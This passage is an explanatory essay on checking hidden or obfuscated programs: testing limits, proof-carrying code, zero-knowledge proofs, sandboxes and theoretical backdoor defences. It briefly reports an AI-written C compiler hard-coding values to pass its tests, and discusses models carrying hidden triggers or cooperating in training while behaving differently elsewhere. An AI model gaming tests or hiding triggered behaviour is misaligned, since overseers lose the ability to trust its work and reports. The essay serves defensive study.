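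Testing could not have shown that ETH was false, because no program running the new algorithm would ever have beaten exhaustive search. Only a proof could show it. By contrast, someone could demonstrate a practical break of AES by recovering a key. The subexponential assumptions behind iO are like ETH because they concern how difficulty grows as problem size increases without limit, so one of them could be false even if every attack at practical sizes fails.

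## Can hidden code be checked without being read?

Someone who receives an obfuscated program must decide whether to run it, and reading it may not help. In the three doors example, even an AI that examined every gate could not tell a door that never opens from one that opens with a secret password. People now face a similar decision about code that isn't hidden. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of Lean, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying "I don't read the diffs anymore" about accepting AI-written changes.

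### What testing misses

Suppose a door's hidden program works correctly, except that one extra 128-bit input, the trigger, also opens the door. A tester who tries N different inputs at random finds the trigger with probability N / 2^128. At 10^18 tests a second, the tester would need more than five trillion years to have an even chance of finding it.

Random tests are much better at showing that a program is usually right than that it is always right. In March 2026, Google tested a secret design for a quantum computation on 9,024 random inputs for the paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. If the design had been wrong on at least 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would have been at most 0.99^9024, or less than 2^−130. But a program with a single 128-bit trigger would have only about a 3 × 10^−35 chance of failing those tests.

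With readable code, a tester could look for suspicious comparisons and investigate them, but good obfuscation hides them. If the program, like Gauss, activates only on a particular computer, the tester would also have to recreate that computer's setup. A supplier who knows the tests can write a program just to pass them. De Moura says that a C compiler written by Claude contains fixed values that satisfy its test suite but will not work more generally.

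### Code that comes with a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a supplier can still prove a property of a particular program. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed attaching such a proof to the binary, a technique they called proof-carrying code. The user publishes a safety policy, and the supplier adds a formal proof that the machine code obeys it. The proof may be difficult to find, but the user's computer can check it mechanically. As *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) points out, the user doesn't have to trust the supplier or the compiler.

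Researchers have adapted this idea for eBPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux already checks that these programs use memory safely and always finish, but it rejects some that are safe. In an example from Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, a program has 800 bytes of space. It first writes u bytes, then writes at most 800 − u more, starting where it stopped. The second write can't go past the end, because

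u + (800 − u) = 800

But Linux tracks the starting point and the length separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so Linux calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The supplier can fix this by attaching a 33-step, 852-byte proof of the missing equation.

The kernel's safety then depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker, which accepted some steps without checking them. They showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. They built a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the claim is true. Users still have to trust other components, including the C compiler and the part of Linux that works out what the supplier must prove.

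A valid proof also covers only what is in the policy. According to Appel and Felten (2001), the early system enforced only simple limits on which memory a program could read, write and execute. A door program could obey those limits and still accept a second, secret PIN. A policy allowing at most one PIN to open the door would rule this out without revealing the PIN.

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. AI has greatly reduced this work. De Moura reports that Claude, with minimal human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. But the theorem does not guarantee that compression makes any file smaller.

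### Proofs about a secret program

The simplest way to prove what an obfuscated program does is to publish the original and the random numbers the obfuscator used, so that anyone can repeat the obfuscation. But that also gives away the program. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

These proofs often show that someone ran a certain program on a certain input and got a certain output. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds, even if the computation took hours. The input can stay secret. For example, a supplier can prove that two secret numbers add up to 5 without revealing whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The secret input can also be a program that a public program tests.

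Google did this with its secret circuit, which would help a quantum computer break elliptic-curve cryptography. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says that this method lets others verify the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors". A public program simulated the circuit on the 9,024 inputs and counted the resources the circuit needed.

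Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Its proof of a false claim, that a circuit needed none of the most resource-intensive operations, passed Google's original verification. The lowest upper limit Google had claimed for these operations was 2.1 million. The false proof passed because bugs in Google's public program let a specially made input produce false figures. Google has fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand.

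Google's secret didn't last long either. In the post *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), one of the designers of Google's circuit, reports that an outside researcher matched the circuit within about two months, using ideas from the team's earlier papers. Gidney adds that announcing a hidden solution attracts attention, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it.

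Even without bugs, Google's proof could not have ruled out a rare trigger, because it covered only 9,024 inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove statements about everything a secret program can do. Suppose the supplier of a lock wants to prove that no visitor ever waits forever. The supplier publishes a whole number for each possible state of the lock, and every step during a wait must lead to a lower number. The numbers can't fall below zero, so the wait must end. Anyone can work out from the numbers which steps would break this rule, and the supplier proves in zero knowledge that the secret program contains none of them.

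This covers rare inputs too, but so far only for small systems. Within two hours, the prototype could handle about 4,000 states for programs of any form, and about two million for a restricted form with simple arithmetic. By comparison, four bytes of memory have over four billion possible states. The supplier must also choose a specification and numbers that don't reveal the program, and the user needs to know that the program being run is the one in the proof.

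In *COA-Secure Obfuscation and Applications* (Canetti, Chakraborty and colleagues), the obfuscated program comes with a proof that the original has a stated structure. This could help with the three doors, because only A's supplier could prove that the original always returns 0, even though doors A and C would still look alike. Door B almost certainly never opens either, but its supplier might have no practical way to prove that no password fits.

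Zero-knowledge proofs also have cryptographic weaknesses. Many use a hash function to generate the random questions that a user would otherwise ask. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), researchers have shown how to take any hash function and build a circuit for which a false statement passes verification in one family of these proofs. Many proofs also rely on elliptic curves, so an attack on those curves could let a supplier forge proofs.

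### Limiting what a program can do

A sandbox blocks a program from using any files, devices or network connections that the user hasn't allowed. It works without a proof and without anyone reading the program, as long as the sandbox itself has no flaws.

For some jobs, it's enough to run the program in a sandbox and check its outputs. If Alice sells Bob a program that factors numbers by a secret method, Bob can run it without network access and multiply the factors to check each answer. The program might fail on some numbers, but Bob will catch any wrong factors, and the program can't send his numbers to Alice. A sandbox doesn't help with the door program, because that program needs permission to open the door and could use the same permission to open it for a second PIN.

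### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Researchers have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that hidden behaviour in a trained model can be infeasible to detect, even for someone with the complete model. It might still be possible to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

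1. The attacker chooses a function f from a given class, and a probability distribution for the inputs.
2. The trigger x* is a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

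The defender can examine the function's full code. The attacker's function must satisfy

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

A real attacker would probably choose the trigger, so the game makes defence easier than it would be in practice. But without a restriction like this, defence can be impossible. If the attacker knew x* from the start, f could be a door that opens only for x*, and f* a door that opens only for another random password. In both cases, the defender would see a door with a random password and an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

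If the class is learnable, meaning that a method can predict a function's answers after seeing enough examples, the defender can use that method. The defender runs the function on random inputs, learns from the answers, and predicts the answer for the suspicious input. Because f* almost always agrees with f, the prediction will usually match f's answer. If the function's actual answer differs from the prediction, the defender raises the alarm.

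If ε is one in a million and the defender uses 200,000 examples, the chance that any of them has an altered answer is at most about one in five. The defender can reduce this risk by repeating the process with new examples and taking a majority vote. The remaining risk depends on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. With m examples and enough votes, the chance of a mistake is at most about 3d/m. If d is 100, the defender is right at least about 99.85% of the time.

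In general, this works when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and no method can do substantially better. The version that works for every class takes exponential time, but a class with an efficient learning method also has an efficient defence.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for circuits in general, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and iO exist. Some circuits compute functions whose output on one input can't be predicted from their outputs on all the others, so a defender can't detect a change there by learning the function. Obfuscation hides the change from anyone who examines the code. A defender with unlimited computing power could still win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is small compared with the number of possible inputs.

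Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose every input is equally likely and each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. If f and f* both reached an answer on x* after checking fewer than 30 bits, they would have checked at most 58 bits between them. They would then disagree on every input that matches x* on those bits, which is at least a fraction 2^−58 of all inputs. If ε is smaller than that, at least one of the trees must check 30 or more bits of x*.

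The original tree almost never does this. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 2^−30, so with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf that deep is at most about one in a million. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever an input passes through 30 or more questions. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no learning.

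Similar checks may fail for other kinds of program. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a trigger that never gives any gate an unusual combination of inputs, so watching the gates would not expose the trigger. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers.

Sometimes a user can avoid a trigger without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues give efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, using only black-box access. The bank's scoring program, which multiplies facts about an applicant by fixed weights and adds a constant, shows how this can work. To score an applicant x, the bank picks random changes r and calculates

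f(x) = (f(x + r) + f(x − r)) / 2

The changes cancel out, so the score is correct. But the program never receives x, and the two altered applicants are very unlikely to match a rare trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker hides behaviour in a model only through the labels of its training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule for the trigger. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This works because the attacker's training process had to learn the rule too, so the defender can repeat it. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get before an attack, and the result doesn't cover other ways of hiding behaviour.

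### Refuse it, or ask for a proof?

One advantage of refusing to run unreadable code is that a reader may notice a danger nobody thought to put in the safety policy. But readers also miss things. De Moura points out that the Heartbleed bug, which exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review. *Quantitative Toolchain Assurance* (2023) ranks proof-carrying code among the most rigorous evidence that a program is safe to run. When the user can state exactly what matters, a checked proof seems better than a careful reading because it covers every input, including a 128-bit trigger.

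The supplier can reasonably be expected to provide the proof, since it has the original program. Without a proof, a user should run hidden code only in a sandbox, and only for jobs where a wrong answer is harmless or easy to detect. This rule would exclude some safe programs, such as door B, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of protecting a lock or a payment system.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* recommends that people write the specification and let AI write both the program and its proof. People then need only a small proof checker to verify the program. This works well for a compression library, because people agree on what it should do. De Moura notes that for a medical device or a voting system, someone has to decide what "correct" means.

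A large trained model is even harder to check, because nobody has specified precisely how it should behave in every conversation. Christiano and colleagues are interested in triggers partly because a model might learn to cooperate in training and behave differently elsewhere. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, and suggest that training records could help expose this change in behaviour. A user with only the finished model would have to rely on testing it and limiting what it can do.
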